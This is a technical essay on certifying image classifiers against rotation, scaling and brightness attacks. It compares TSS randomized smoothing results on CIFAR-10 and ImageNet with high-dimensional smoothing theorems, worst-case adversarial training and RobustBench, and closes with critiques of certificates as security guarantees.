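Networks like LipNeXt could make the rotation certificate deterministic, because TSS already computes the distance between rotated pictures without random sampling. Their certified radii are smaller, so they would need a finer grid of angles. However, each angle takes only one run of the network, so a grid of 10,000 angles, one every 0.006°, would take as many runs as a single smoothing vote. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of upright images at radius 0.14. Its result for rotation would depend on how many of those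 images are still classified correctly by a large enough margin at every angle, and on the network's accuracy after training on rotated pictures.

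## Why certified accuracy falls between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Better networks might raise the 30.4% certified accuracy for rotation on ImageNet, but TSS already certifies 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images against the same rotations with an ordinary network. Li and colleagues tested four attacks with equal ranges on both datasets. ImageNet is harder even without an attack. Their undefended networks label 88.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and 74.4% of ImageNet images. Dividing each certified accuracy by the undefended accuracy adjusts for this difference and gives the share of accuracy that remains under certification.

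| Attack range | Where the noise goes | CIFAR-10 certified | ImageNet certified | CIFAR-10 surviving share | ImageNet surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | brightness | 87.0% | 70.0% | 98% | 94% |
| Contrast and brightness ±40% each | contrast and brightness | 82.4% | 61.4% | 93% | 83% |
| Rotation ±30° | pixels | 63.6% | 30.4% | 72% | 41% |
| Scaling ±30% | pixels | 58.8% | 26.4% | 66% | 35% |

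On ImageNet, certified accuracy is at least 83% of undefended accuracy when the defense adds noise to the attacker's parameters, but at most 41% when it adds noise to the pixels. Four attacks are too few to show that pixel noise causes the larger drop, because rotation and scaling, the two attacks defended with pixel noise, are also the only two that resample the image.

The table leaves out blur and translation because Li and colleagues set those ranges in pixels and chose larger ones for ImageNet. The surviving share for blur is 72% on CIFAR-10 and 69% on ImageNet. But the strongest blur has a standard deviation of 4 pixels on CIFAR-10, where images are 32 pixels wide, and 6 pixels on ImageNet, where they are 224 pixels wide, so the CIFAR-10 blur hides far more of the picture.

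### Where the accuracy goes

An image can drop out at three stages: the undefended network mislabels it, the smoothed classifier mislabels it, or the certificate fails.

| Attack and dataset | Undefended accuracy | Benign accuracy after smoothing | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| Brightness, ImageNet | 74.4% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Rotation, CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 82.6% | 63.6% |
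| Rotation, ImageNet | 74.4% | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| Scaling, CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Scaling, ImageNet | 74.4% | 50.8% | 26.4% |

Certified accuracy against rotation is 2.09 times as high on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. This ratio is the product of three factors: 1.19 from the undefended network's accuracy, 1.50 from the accuracy lost to smoothing, and 1.17 from failed certificates. More than half of the gap (on a logarithmic scale) therefore comes from smoothing, which makes the classifier worse at recognising upright pictures. For scaling, the factors are 1.19, 1.32 and 1.42, so failed certificates contribute slightly more than smoothing.

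### A thousand classes

More than 100 of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds. Noise that leaves a dog recognisable may still hide its breed, splitting the vote between similar breeds. Certification can then fail, because it requires a clear majority at every angle.

Two comparisons from earlier sections keep the image size fixed and change the classes. In Fischer and colleagues' results, the ratio of certified accuracy to the base classifier's accuracy falls from 78% on the 10-class Restricted ImageNet to 24% on full ImageNet. On small images, TSS certifies 70.6% of CIFAR-10 against rotations within ±10°, but only 36.7% of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

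This is the strongest evidence for any of the causes, but it concerns the difficulty of the whole task, not just the number of classes. For example, CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. The brightness result shows that having a thousand classes does little harm by itself. The ImageNet model keeps 94% of its undefended accuracy there, because brightness noise leaves the details visible.

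The usual way of computing certificates adds a smaller penalty. Cohen and colleagues proved a certified radius of

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)),

where *p*_A is the winner's vote share and *p*_B the runner-up's. TSS replaces *p*_B with 1 − *p*_A, as if all votes against the winner went to one rival. If the winner has 80% and the runner-up 5%, this lowers the radius from 1.24σ to 0.84σ. If the winner has 45% and the runner-up 20%, the full formula still gives 0.36σ, but the simplified one gives no certificate. Split votes like these are more likely with many similar classes. The loss shrinks as the winner approaches 100%, so it matters least for the images that are easiest to certify.

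### Longer distances in larger images

Rotation certificates have to cover the ℓ2 distance between the picture at any angle and the picture at the nearest grid angle. This distance depends on resolution, which can be seen by comparing 32×32 and 224×224 copies of a smooth picture, each rotated by the same small angle.

- Each source point moves seven times as many pixels in the large copy.
- Colours change only one-seventh as much from one pixel to the next, so each colour value changes by about the same amount as in the small copy.
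- The large copy has 49 times as many values, so the ℓ2 distance is √49 = 7 times as long.

A large photograph usually also contains fine detail that is lost in a small one, which increases the distance further. The safety margin in the distance bound can grow even more. If neighbouring pixels differ as sharply in the large image as in the small one, the Lipschitz constant is 7³ = 343 times as large. Because the bound applies to the squared distance, the bound on the distance itself would be about √343 ≈ 18.5 times as large if it consisted mostly of margin.

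The classifier needs a larger certified radius on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, or the certifier needs a finer grid. For rotation, Li and colleagues used pixel noise of σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5 on ImageNet. With 10,000 noisy copies, σ = 0.05 can certify a radius of at most about 0.15, so at least the 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images certified at that noise level have a distance bound below 0.15. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 certifies only 9.8% of images.

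A loose distance bound alone can sharply lower certified accuracy. For CIFAR-10 rotations within ±10° combined with brightness changes of ±10%, certified accuracy at σ = 0.12 falls from 60.4% to 3.4% when the grid has 56 angles instead of 556. On MNIST, Li and colleagues certified scaling combined with brightness changes, both within ±50%. At σ = 0.05, reducing the fine steps between grid points from 500 to 50 lowered certified accuracy from 97.2% to 18.8%.

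The geometry is certain, and these experiments show that the bound matters. It is less clear how much the bound lowers certified accuracy on ImageNet, because the published comparison of grid sizes covers only CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

### Noise that hides detail

The ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, trained on noise but not on rotated pictures, show how much accuracy the noise costs by itself.

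| Pixel noise σ | Benign accuracy, Cohen and colleagues | Benign accuracy, TSS rotation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 55.6% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46.2% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 32.2% |

The TSS classifier is about 11 points lower at every noise level. Its training on rotated pictures and the black mask over the corners are likely reasons. At σ = 0.5, the rotation defence lowers accuracy on unrotated images by 28 points. Pixel noise seems to account for about 17 of those points and the rest of the defence for about 11. This split is approximate because the two groups also trained their networks differently.

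*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) offers a theoretical reason for the loss. At some noise levels, a smoothed classifier can represent fewer classification rules, so even ideal training could not recover all the lost accuracy.

There is strong evidence that noise lowers accuracy, because the effect appears within each dataset as well as between them. On CIFAR-10, raising σ from 0.05 to 0.12 lowers benign accuracy from 82.0% to 72.2% and certified accuracy for ±30° rotations from 63.6% to 59.0%.

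### Higher resolution also helps

Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger image can tolerate more noise before it becomes unrecognisable. They compare images of 224×224 and 56×56 pixels. Averaging each 4×4 block of the larger image produces the smaller one, and averaging 16 independent noise values divides their standard deviation by four. The larger image can therefore take four times as much noise and show its coarse content equally well.

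Averaging a 224×224 ImageNet image down to 32×32, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, divides the standard deviation of its noise by seven. Noise of σ = 0.5 therefore becomes about 0.07, close to the 0.05 that Li and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet noise is ten times as strong per pixel, but it hides the coarse content of the picture only slightly more.

Higher resolution also allows more noise, which nearly cancels the disadvantage of a longer distance to the nearest grid angle. For a smooth picture, both the distance and the allowed noise become seven times as large. The certified radius grows in proportion to the noise, so the same grid of angles would still be enough.

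The cancellation fails for fine detail because averaging removes the detail along with the noise, so it can't help a classifier that needs the texture of a dog's coat. Sharp detail also increases the distances. Higher resolution therefore probably lowers certified accuracy mainly when classes look alike. Certifying the same ImageNet pictures at several resolutions would test this, but the TSS experiments use one resolution per dataset.

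In practice, ImageNet's higher resolution doesn't lead to larger certified radii. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, note that the winning class's vote share, and with it the certified ℓ2 radius, is similar across datasets of different image sizes. The harder task may offset the benefit of the extra pixels.

### The cost of more angles

A finer grid of angles would reduce the need for noise, but each added angle requires another vote. Li and colleagues needed an average of 141 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image against rotation and 2,358 seconds for an ImageNet image, about 17 times as long. Certifying against brightness changes, which requires only one vote, took 4.4 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 45.1 seconds on ImageNet, so much of the increase comes from running a network on larger images.

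Computing time need not grow in proportion to precision, though. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with rotation and brightness at σ = 0.05, Li and colleagues used ten times as many fine angles between grid angles. Computing the distance bound took about 20 seconds longer, but average certification time fell from 490 to 62 seconds. With a tighter bound, the certifier needs a smaller majority of votes and can stop sampling earlier.

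The amount of computation required is a plausible reason for the low ImageNet figure, but the evidence is indirect. Differences in training may also contribute. Li and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network, a 110-layer ResNet, from scratch for 150 epochs, but fine-tuned the ImageNet network for only two. No experiment isolates the effect of this difference.

### What the theorems on high dimensions prove

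Three papers from 2020 show that randomized smoothing faces mathematical limits on large images, a problem often called the curse of dimensionality. These limits depend on how one measures the attacker's change to an image's *d* colour values. The ℓ1 distance adds up the absolute changes, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. A bound on the ℓ∞ distance lets the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly.

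| Measure of the change | Largest useful radius (Yang and colleagues) | Noise needed per value for a fixed radius (Blum and colleagues) | Largest radius with independent noise σ (Kumar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | at most a constant | no result | no useful limit |
| ℓ2 | at most a constant | at least a constant | at most a multiple of σ |
| ℓ∞ | shrinks like 1/√*d* | grows like √*d* | shrinks like σ/√*d* |

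#### Independent noise

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, study noise that is independent for each colour value. Their proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all the values. Independent noise partly cancels in this sum, which varies by only about σ√*d*. An attacker who raises every value by ε shifts the sum by ε*d*, with no cancellation. The attack therefore overwhelms the noise once ε is a few times σ/√*d*. For ℓ∞ changes, the exact limit on the radius is

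σ/(2√2 · √*d*) × (1/√(1 − *p*_A) + 1/√*p*_B).

Suppose σ = 0.5, the top class gets 99% of the vote and the runner-up gets 1%. On a 224×224 image, the Gaussian certificate then covers a change of 0.8 brightness levels per value in an 8-bit file, and no independent noise can certify more than 2.3 levels. Both figures are seven times as large on a CIFAR-10 image.

The attack that raises every value by ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√*d*. When it overwhelms the noise, this length is a few times σ, whatever the image size, which is why the ℓ2 radius for Gaussian smoothing does not shrink as images get larger. It may shrink with other kinds of noise. For example, if the noise for each value is drawn uniformly from a fixed interval, the ℓ2 radius also shrinks like σ/√*d*.

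#### Any noise

A cleverer distribution can't avoid the problem for ℓ∞ changes. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise, including noise that varies together across pixels. They ask how strong it must be to certify a radius ε for every possible base classifier whenever the winner leads by more than a share δ of the vote. For 99% of the colour values, the variance must be at least a constant times

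ε² *d*(1 − δ)/δ².

In the proof, the noise must look nearly the same before and after the attacker shifts it, because otherwise some base classifier could tell the two apart. In a single direction, this requires noise about as wide as the shift. Blum and colleagues then find at least *d*/2 perpendicular directions in which the attacker can shift the noise by ε√*d*, and add up the noise that each direction requires.

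A common test lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 of the 256 levels, which gives an ℓ2 length of up to 12.2 on ImageNet and 1.7 on CIFAR-10. Certifying robustness to these changes through an ℓ2 radius, with 99% of the vote, would require Gaussian noise with σ = 5.2 on ImageNet and 0.75 on CIFAR-10. Colour values span a range of only 1, so noise with σ = 5.2 leaves almost nothing of the picture. Blum and colleagues show that smoothing can do little better than this ℓ2 approach.

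#### Noise that adapts to the image

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang et al., 2020) also allows the noise distribution to differ from image to image. It adds a mild accuracy requirement that, for any two images at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier can still distinguish their noisy copies. Under this requirement, the certified radius is at most a constant for ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes, and at most a constant divided by √*d* for ℓ∞ changes. Gaussian noise already achieves these rates.

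The constant limit for ℓ2 is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' point about resolution, because it applies when the images to be told apart are a fixed distance from each other. If the same pictures are stored at seven times the resolution, the ℓ2 distances between them grow about sevenfold, and the limit on the radius grows with them.

#### Ways round the limits

All these limits apply to certificates that use only the vote shares under one kind of noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues take a second vote with different noise and prove an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√*d* for sufficiently large *d*, or 7.8σ at ImageNet size. This result assumes that the base classifier labels every copy correctly when the noise is below a certain length. No finite sample can confirm this assumption, but they report that the second vote consistently gives larger radii than standard smoothing in practice, including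 on ImageNet.

Reducing *d* is another option. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) both add the noise in a space with fewer dimensions than the original image.

### Why noise on a few parameters escapes

Brightness smoothing certifies 70.0% of ImageNet images against shifts of up to 0.4, or 102 brightness levels in every pixel. In ℓ∞ distance, this is over 100 times what pixel noise achieved in the example above. This is possible because the attacker must change every pixel value by the same amount, so the certificate only has to cover a single line through the space of images, whereas an ℓ∞ certificate must cover every combination of changes.

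Brightness noise shifts all *d* colour values in an image by the same random amount, so nothing cancels and their sum varies by σ*d*. An attack of size *b* shifts the sum by *bd*. The ratio of attack to noise is therefore *b*/σ for an image of any size. In the theorems, the relevant dimension is then the number of parameters that receive noise, which is one for brightness and two for contrast with brightness.

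Rotation also has only one parameter, but TSS certifies it with pixel noise, so *d* is 150,528. Certified accuracy falls from 63.6% to 30.4% because the distance between images rotated to neighbouring angles grows with image size, and the ImageNet classifier can't tolerate enough extra noise to compensate. Even with such a large *d*, the theorems don't directly explain this fall, because the rotation certificate relies on ℓ2 radii, which don't have to shrink as images grow.

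## The gap between certified and empirical accuracy

TSS certifies 30.4% of ImageNet images against rotations within ±30°, but the same smoothed classifier labels 37.8% correctly under the strongest attack Li and colleagues tried. This 7.4-point gap is the smallest of the three losses that separate an undefended network's accuracy from the certified figure.

| Classifier and test | Accuracy | Images out of 500 | Loss from the row above |
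|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network, no attack | 74.4% | 372 | |
| Smoothed classifier, no attack | 46.2% | 231 | 28.2 points |
| Smoothed classifier, strongest attack tried | 37.8% | 189 | 8.4 points |
| Smoothed classifier, certified | 30.4% | 152 | 7.4 points |

Almost two-thirds of the total loss occurs before any attack, mainly because the pixel noise required for the certificate hides image detail. Even a perfect proof technique could raise this classifier's certified accuracy by at most 7.4 points, the last part of that loss.

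### Comparison with an undefended network

Under the same rotation attacks, the undefended network still labels 37.0% of the images correctly, only four images fewer than the smoothed classifier. For scaling, the undefended network labels 49.8% correctly, compared with 36.4% for the smoothed classifier.

| Attack range | Undefended, attacked | Smoothed, no attack | Smoothed, attacked | Certified |
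|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 18.4% | 72.2% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| Translation up to 100 pixels | 46.2% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Rotation ±30° | 37.0% | 46.2% | 37.8% | 30.4% |
| Scaling ±30% | 49.8% | 50.8% | 36.4% | 26.4% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 21.2% | 45.8% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| Scaling ±30%, brightness ±30% | 8.8% | 50.8% | 36.0% | 23.4% |

Li and colleagues give two reasons for the rotation and scaling results. They consider a single rotation or scaling too weak to defeat even an undefended network, and they note that the defence lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which carries over to attacked ones. The second reason fits the figures better, since rotation is strong enough to halve the undefended network's accuracy. The smoothed classifier loses only 18% of its correct answers to rotation, but its accuracy on unaltered images is 28 points lower than the undefended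 network's. Under scaling, it loses 28% of its correct answers and the undefended network loses 33%, so smoothing adds little resistance while lowering accuracy on unaltered images by 24 points.

Smoothing clearly helps once the attacker can also change the brightness. The undefended network's accuracy then falls to 21.2% for rotation and 8.8% for scaling, while the smoothed classifier's accuracy stays near 36% for both.

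The losses are distributed differently for brightness and translation. Brightness smoothing lowers accuracy by 2.2 points before any attack, the attack lowers it by another 1.8, and certified accuracy is only 0.4 points below accuracy under attack. Translation smoothing lowers accuracy by 1.4 points and the attack by another 3.8, but certified accuracy is 19.2 points below accuracy under attack.

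### The attacks

In the random attack, Li and colleagues draw 100 angles uniformly from the range and rotate the image by each. The image counts towards the attacked accuracy only if the classifier labels all 100 versions correctly. A second attack, Random+, draws angles near the ends of the range more often, on the assumption that large rotations are more likely to fool a classifier. About 41% of its angles lie beyond ±24°, compared with 20% for uniform draws.

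The third attack is named after projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method for attacking pixels, but it computes no gradient with respect to the angle. It starts from 100 angles drawn as in Random+. From each one, it tries a 6° step in each direction, moves to the angle with the higher loss, and repeats this ten times without leaving the range. The attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels the image at any of the 100 final angles.

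The number of starting angles affects the two classifiers differently. The table gives their accuracy against rotation.

| Classifier | Attack | 10 starts | 20 starts | 50 starts | 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed | Random | 40.2% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 37.8% |
| Smoothed | Random+ | 39.0% | 38.6% | 38.0% | 37.8% |
| Smoothed | PGD | 40.4% | 39.8% | 39.8% | 39.4% |
| Undefended | Random | 47.8% | 44.4% | 41.4% | 40.0% |
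| Undefended | Random+ | 45.0% | 43.6% | 40.6% | 38.8% |
| Undefended | PGD | 39.6% | 38.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |

PGD is the strongest attack on the undefended network but the weakest on the smoothed one. Li and colleagues suspect that its objective is slightly wrong, because the classifier does not always misclassify the image at the angle with the highest loss.

At 100 starts, the undefended network's accuracy is still falling while the smoothed classifier's has almost levelled off, so a longer search would probably widen the smoothed classifier's narrow lead on rotation. For translation, the undefended network's accuracy under Random+ falls from 50.6% with 50 shifts to 46.2% with 100, so its true robust accuracy is probably well below the published figure.

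The 37.8% is also the lowest accuracy under any single attack. Counting only the images that the model classifies correctly under all three attacks could give a lower figure.

### Loose proofs or missed attacks

The 7.4-point gap consists of 37 images. For each image, either the classifier is robust but the proof fails to show it, or some angle fools the classifier but the attack missed it.

A rotation attack varies only the angle, so an attacker can search the range almost exhaustively. Even random draws are likely to miss only very narrow failures. If the classifier errs on a total of 3° of the 60° range, the probability that 100 uniform draws all miss the errors is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The probability rises to 19% if the errors cover 1° and 85% if they cover 0.1°.

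The attack results make failures as wide as 1° an unlikely explanation for the gap. If each of the 37 images had one, doubling the uniform draws from 50 to 100 should have exposed roughly 50 more vulnerable images, but it exposed only three. Failures about 0.1° wide would fit the results, but the classifier would have to switch to a wrong answer and back within that range on dozens of images.

Loose proofs are the more likely cause, and the CIFAR-10 experiment on the number of fine angles shows directly that they can create a large gap. In that experiment, a tighter distance bound raised certified accuracy from 42.0% to 70.2% at the same noise level. The ImageNet proof has the same safety margin in its distance bound, assumes the same worst-case base classifier, and is subject to the same limit from 10,000 noisy copies.

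The certification run could largely show whether failures come from successful attacks or from the limits of the proof, because it takes a vote at each grid angle until one fails. If the wrong class wins at that angle, the run has found a successful attack. If the right class wins by too small a margin, the classification is correct but the proof can't certify it. The main results report only the total number of failures.

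The translation gap comes even more clearly from loose proofs. With 100 random shifts, an untested shift is on average about 9 pixels from the nearest tested one. Under the smoothing theorem with σ = 30 pixels, moving 9 pixels changes Φ⁻¹ of the vote share by at most 0.3, so a class with more than 62% of the vote at the tested shift still wins at the untested one. But the certificate for 100 pixels requires 99.96% of the vote on the original image.

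Missed attacks matter more when the attacker controls several parameters. The combination of blur, translation, contrast and brightness has five, and 100 starting points cover that space thinly. The smoothed classifier's accuracy under PGD still falls as starting points are added, from 48.2% with 50 to 47.4% with 100. Its certified accuracy is 32.8%, and both causes may contribute to the gap between certified and PGD accuracy.

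### Training against the worst rotation

Researchers had measured ImageNet accuracy under worst-case rotation before anyone could certify it. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Logan Engstrom and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 by rotating 299×299-pixel images by up to 30° in either direction and shifting them by up to 24 pixels. Their grid combined 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, giving 775 versions of each image.

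One study found that gradients are a poor guide to harmful rotations. A gradient attack with 200 steps left a standard network with 63.1% accuracy, while taking the worst of ten random combinations of angle and shift left 47.8%, and searching a full grid of combinations left 31.4%. The loss has many local peaks as the angle and shift change, and a gradient search gets stuck on them. The angles that fool a network are also scattered over the range instead of forming one block.

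Engstrom and colleagues then compared training methods. Worst-of-10 training tries ten random rotations and shifts of each training image and trains the network on the one with the highest loss.

| Training | No attack | One random rotation | Worst of 31 angles | Worst of 775 rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 67.9% | 45.0% | 31.4% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 69.3% | 47.3% | 32.9% |
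| Worst of 10 | 76.1% | 73.7% | 61.1% | 52.8% |

Training on random rotations barely improves worst-case accuracy and lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 10 points. Worst-of-10 training raises worst-case accuracy against rotation by 16 points without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. Adding a vote over randomly transformed copies brings accuracy against the full grid to 56%.

A theorem in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) helps explain why robustness to rotation need not reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. It assumes that rotating a picture within the allowed range never changes its correct label. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the classifier that does best under worst-case rotation then also does as well as any on unaltered pictures.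 Training sets are finite, so robustness can still reduce accuracy in practice. But the theorem and the worst-of-10 result both suggest that most of the 28.2 points lost to TSS smoothing are due to the proof method. TSS also trains on random rotations, not on the worst of several.

The 61.1% is not directly comparable with the smoothed classifier's 37.8%, because the image sizes, borders and numbers of angles differ. The border alone can greatly affect accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues added black space around each picture so that rotation cut nothing off, and retrained the standard network on these pictures, its accuracy against the 31 angles fell from 45.0% to 23.8%.

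### Whether a dense grid test is enough

These results support the objection that certification is unnecessary if an attacker can choose only an angle, since a tester could classify each picture at 10,000 angles instead. This would take as many runs of an ordinary network as a single smoothing vote with 10,000 copies. It would need no pixel noise, so the network could keep its full accuracy.

For rotation alone, the objection is strong. The worst-of-10 network's accuracy on the 31-angle grid is twice the certified accuracy of TSS. A finer grid would lower the worst-of-10 network's accuracy, but probably not by half. In the TSS tests, going from 10 random angles to 100 lowered the undefended network's accuracy by about eight points.

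Testing a grid of rotation angles does not prove that the network is correct at the angles between them, and an attacker can search those angles most closely where the network is least certain. The TSS certificate covers these intermediate angles too, but it requires adding noise to the pixels.

Grids also become impractical as the attack gains parameters. With 100 values for each parameter, rotation with brightness needs 10,000 combinations, and the five-parameter attack needs ten billion. No grid can cover small changes to 150,528 colour values. Against a combination of rotation, brightness changes and an ℓ2 change of up to 0.05, the undefended network has 14.0% accuracy, while the smoothed classifier has 36.4% accuracy and 26.6% certified accuracy.

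Training on the worst rotation might narrow that difference, but it does not by itself protect against pixel changes. Engstrom and colleagues found that the damage from rotations and shifts roughly adds to the damage from small pixel changes. Testing a fine grid of angles is therefore more informative than a certificate when an attacker can only rotate the image, but certificates become more valuable when several changes can occur together.

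### How current models handle rotation

Vision models have grown much larger since the TSS and worst-of-10 experiments, but rotation still affects them. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared the internal features of original and rotated pictures in four encoders: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and the one in Qwen2.5-VL. The similarity fell as the angle increased for all four, most steeply for DINOv2.

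But DINOv2 does very well against other changes. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models on ImageNet against random perturbations, two kinds of geometric masks, added objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest average attack success rate, 10.3%, and the next largest was close behind. Robustness to masks and corruptions may therefore not carry over to rotation. The evidence is indirect, though, since a classifier can still be right after its features change.

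In these tests, robustness improves slowly with scale. On a line fitted by Zimmerli and colleagues, the average attack success rate falls from about 36% for models trained on 1.2 million images to 23% for models trained on 22 billion. Part of that improvement comes from model size, because models trained on more data also tend to be larger.

Some recent methods leave the classifier unchanged and try to turn the image upright first, a step called canonicalization. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) uses large pretrained models to find the version of an image that looks most typical. With CLIP on ImageNet, its method outperformed an earlier trained method by up to 11 points in a test with eight fixed orientations.

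In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared about 20 ways of scoring how unusual a picture looks and nine ways of searching for a better orientation. Distance-based scores, combined with random search and local refinement, worked best overall. Realigning a picture that is already upright can make the classifier less accurate, so their method changes a picture only when its score marks it as unusual. An attacker could target the scoring step as well as the classifier, and the method offers no proof of robustness.

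Some changes to training barely affect accuracy on rotated images. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains classifiers to rely on the same parts of a picture before and after a geometric change. For ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, this raised accuracy on scaled images by 0.82 points and lowered accuracy on rotated images by 0.16.

Results for small shifts are more encouraging. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) redesigns a vision transformer so that its output depends less on where an object falls on the pixel grid. The redesigned model consistently outperformed several other transformers against worst-case shifts on ImageNet, including shifts of less than a pixel.

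A limited literature search up to December 2026 found no test of a 2025 or 2026 model against the worst rotation within ±30° on ImageNet. The closest result is from 2023, when a large BEiT transformer kept 65.6% accuracy as Wang and colleagues searched over combinations of rotation within ±20°, shifts and scaling. Current models may do better, but average accuracy over fixed or random angles cannot show this.

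### The best accuracy under small pixel attacks

RobustBench, a standard public ranking of classifiers' robustness to small pixel changes, tests them with AutoAttack. On its ImageNet list, the attacker may change every colour value by up to 4/255 of its range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top entry labels 62.1% of images correctly under attack and 78.8% without one. This entry is a large Swin transformer with MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network's internal features after training. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so later work may have improved on this result.

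Bunzel also found that the 30 robust ImageNet models on the list are on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same design. Smoothing for the rotation certificate lowers this accuracy by 28.2 points.

Certified accuracy is far below accuracy under attack in this setting. An attacker who changes every value in a 224×224 image by 4/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 6.1. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify only 29% of images even at about half that distance.

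Missed attacks are also a more serious concern for pixel changes than for rotation, because an image has 150,528 values to change and no search can try nearly all the combinations. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet images with both AutoAttack and a PGD-type gradient attack. For 11 of these models, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack, so the gradient attack alone would have overstated their robustness.

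A high rank on RobustBench is weak evidence of robustness to rotation. Engstrom and colleagues found that training against pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy under the worst of 31 rotations from 24.7% to 21.0%.

### Changes outside the certified range

A certificate gives no guarantee for changes outside its threat model. Li and colleagues tested such changes with ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with corruptions such as snow, fog and digital noise. They used 19 types of corruption at the highest of five severity levels. They tested the classifier certified against blur, translation, contrast and brightness, not the rotation classifier.

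| Corruption | Undefended | AugMix | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 19 | 18.3% | 25.7% | 21.9% |
| Pixelation | 19.6% | 39.2% | 55.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 11.2% | 15.2% | 33.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 4.4% | 9.6% | 12.8% |
| Snow | 16.0% | 22.6% | 13.8% |
| Fog | 24.0% | 22.2% | 18.0% |
| Brightness | 56.8% | 56.6% | 35.8% |

AugMix, which had no certified images in the earlier comparison, has a higher average than TSS and does better on 13 of the 19 corruptions. Pixelation and Gaussian blur account for most of TSS's advantage over the undefended network. The TSS training images included blur, changes in brightness and contrast, and faint noise, and training on blur seems to help with other changes that remove fine detail. On the smaller CIFAR-10-C, TSS scores slightly higher than AugMix, at 67.4% against 65.6%.

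The brightness row is surprising because this classifier has certificates for brightness changes. Li and colleagues found that even people struggled to recognise many of the images with the most severe brightness and contrast changes, but this can't fully explain the result, since the undefended network labels 56.8% of the brightened images correctly. The strongest brightening probably exceeds the certified range of ±20%, and the TSS classifier is also less accurate than the undefended network on unaltered images.

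### Whether certificates make a system secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet provide security and may be closer to "security theater". Their main point is that a certificate only guarantees that the answer stays the same, so if an attack has already succeeded, the certificate applies to the wrong answer.

They conclude that the only reliable and useful signal for a deployed system is a missing certificate. Attacked images may tend to have smaller certified radii because they lie near a boundary between classes, but no theory guarantees this.

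Cullen and colleagues accept that an attacker known to stay within the certified distance cannot change the model's answer. Under that condition, a certificate on the received picture shows that an ℓ2 attack did not change the answer, though the answer may still be an ordinary mistake. The TSS rotation certificate starts from the clean picture, so an operator cannot use it to check individual pictures as they arrive.

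Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. A certified region contains no picture that the model classifies differently, so an attacker who knows the radius can search elsewhere. The researchers recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This concern is weaker for rotation, where an attacker can try hundreds of angles without knowing the radius. A system can also use a smoothed classifier without publishing a radius for each picture.

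Their remaining concern is false confidence. An operator who hears that a model is "certified" may drop other protections, although a pixel certificate usually doesn't cover rotations, hidden behaviour planted during training, or theft of the model. Always stating the attack range and certified accuracy alongside the word "certified" would address much of this concern. Uncertified defences can also create false confidence. Cullen and colleagues themselves describe a cycle in which researchers propose defences and new attacks break them, and RobustBench cites uncertainty about which defences work as its reason for focusing on tests with attacks.
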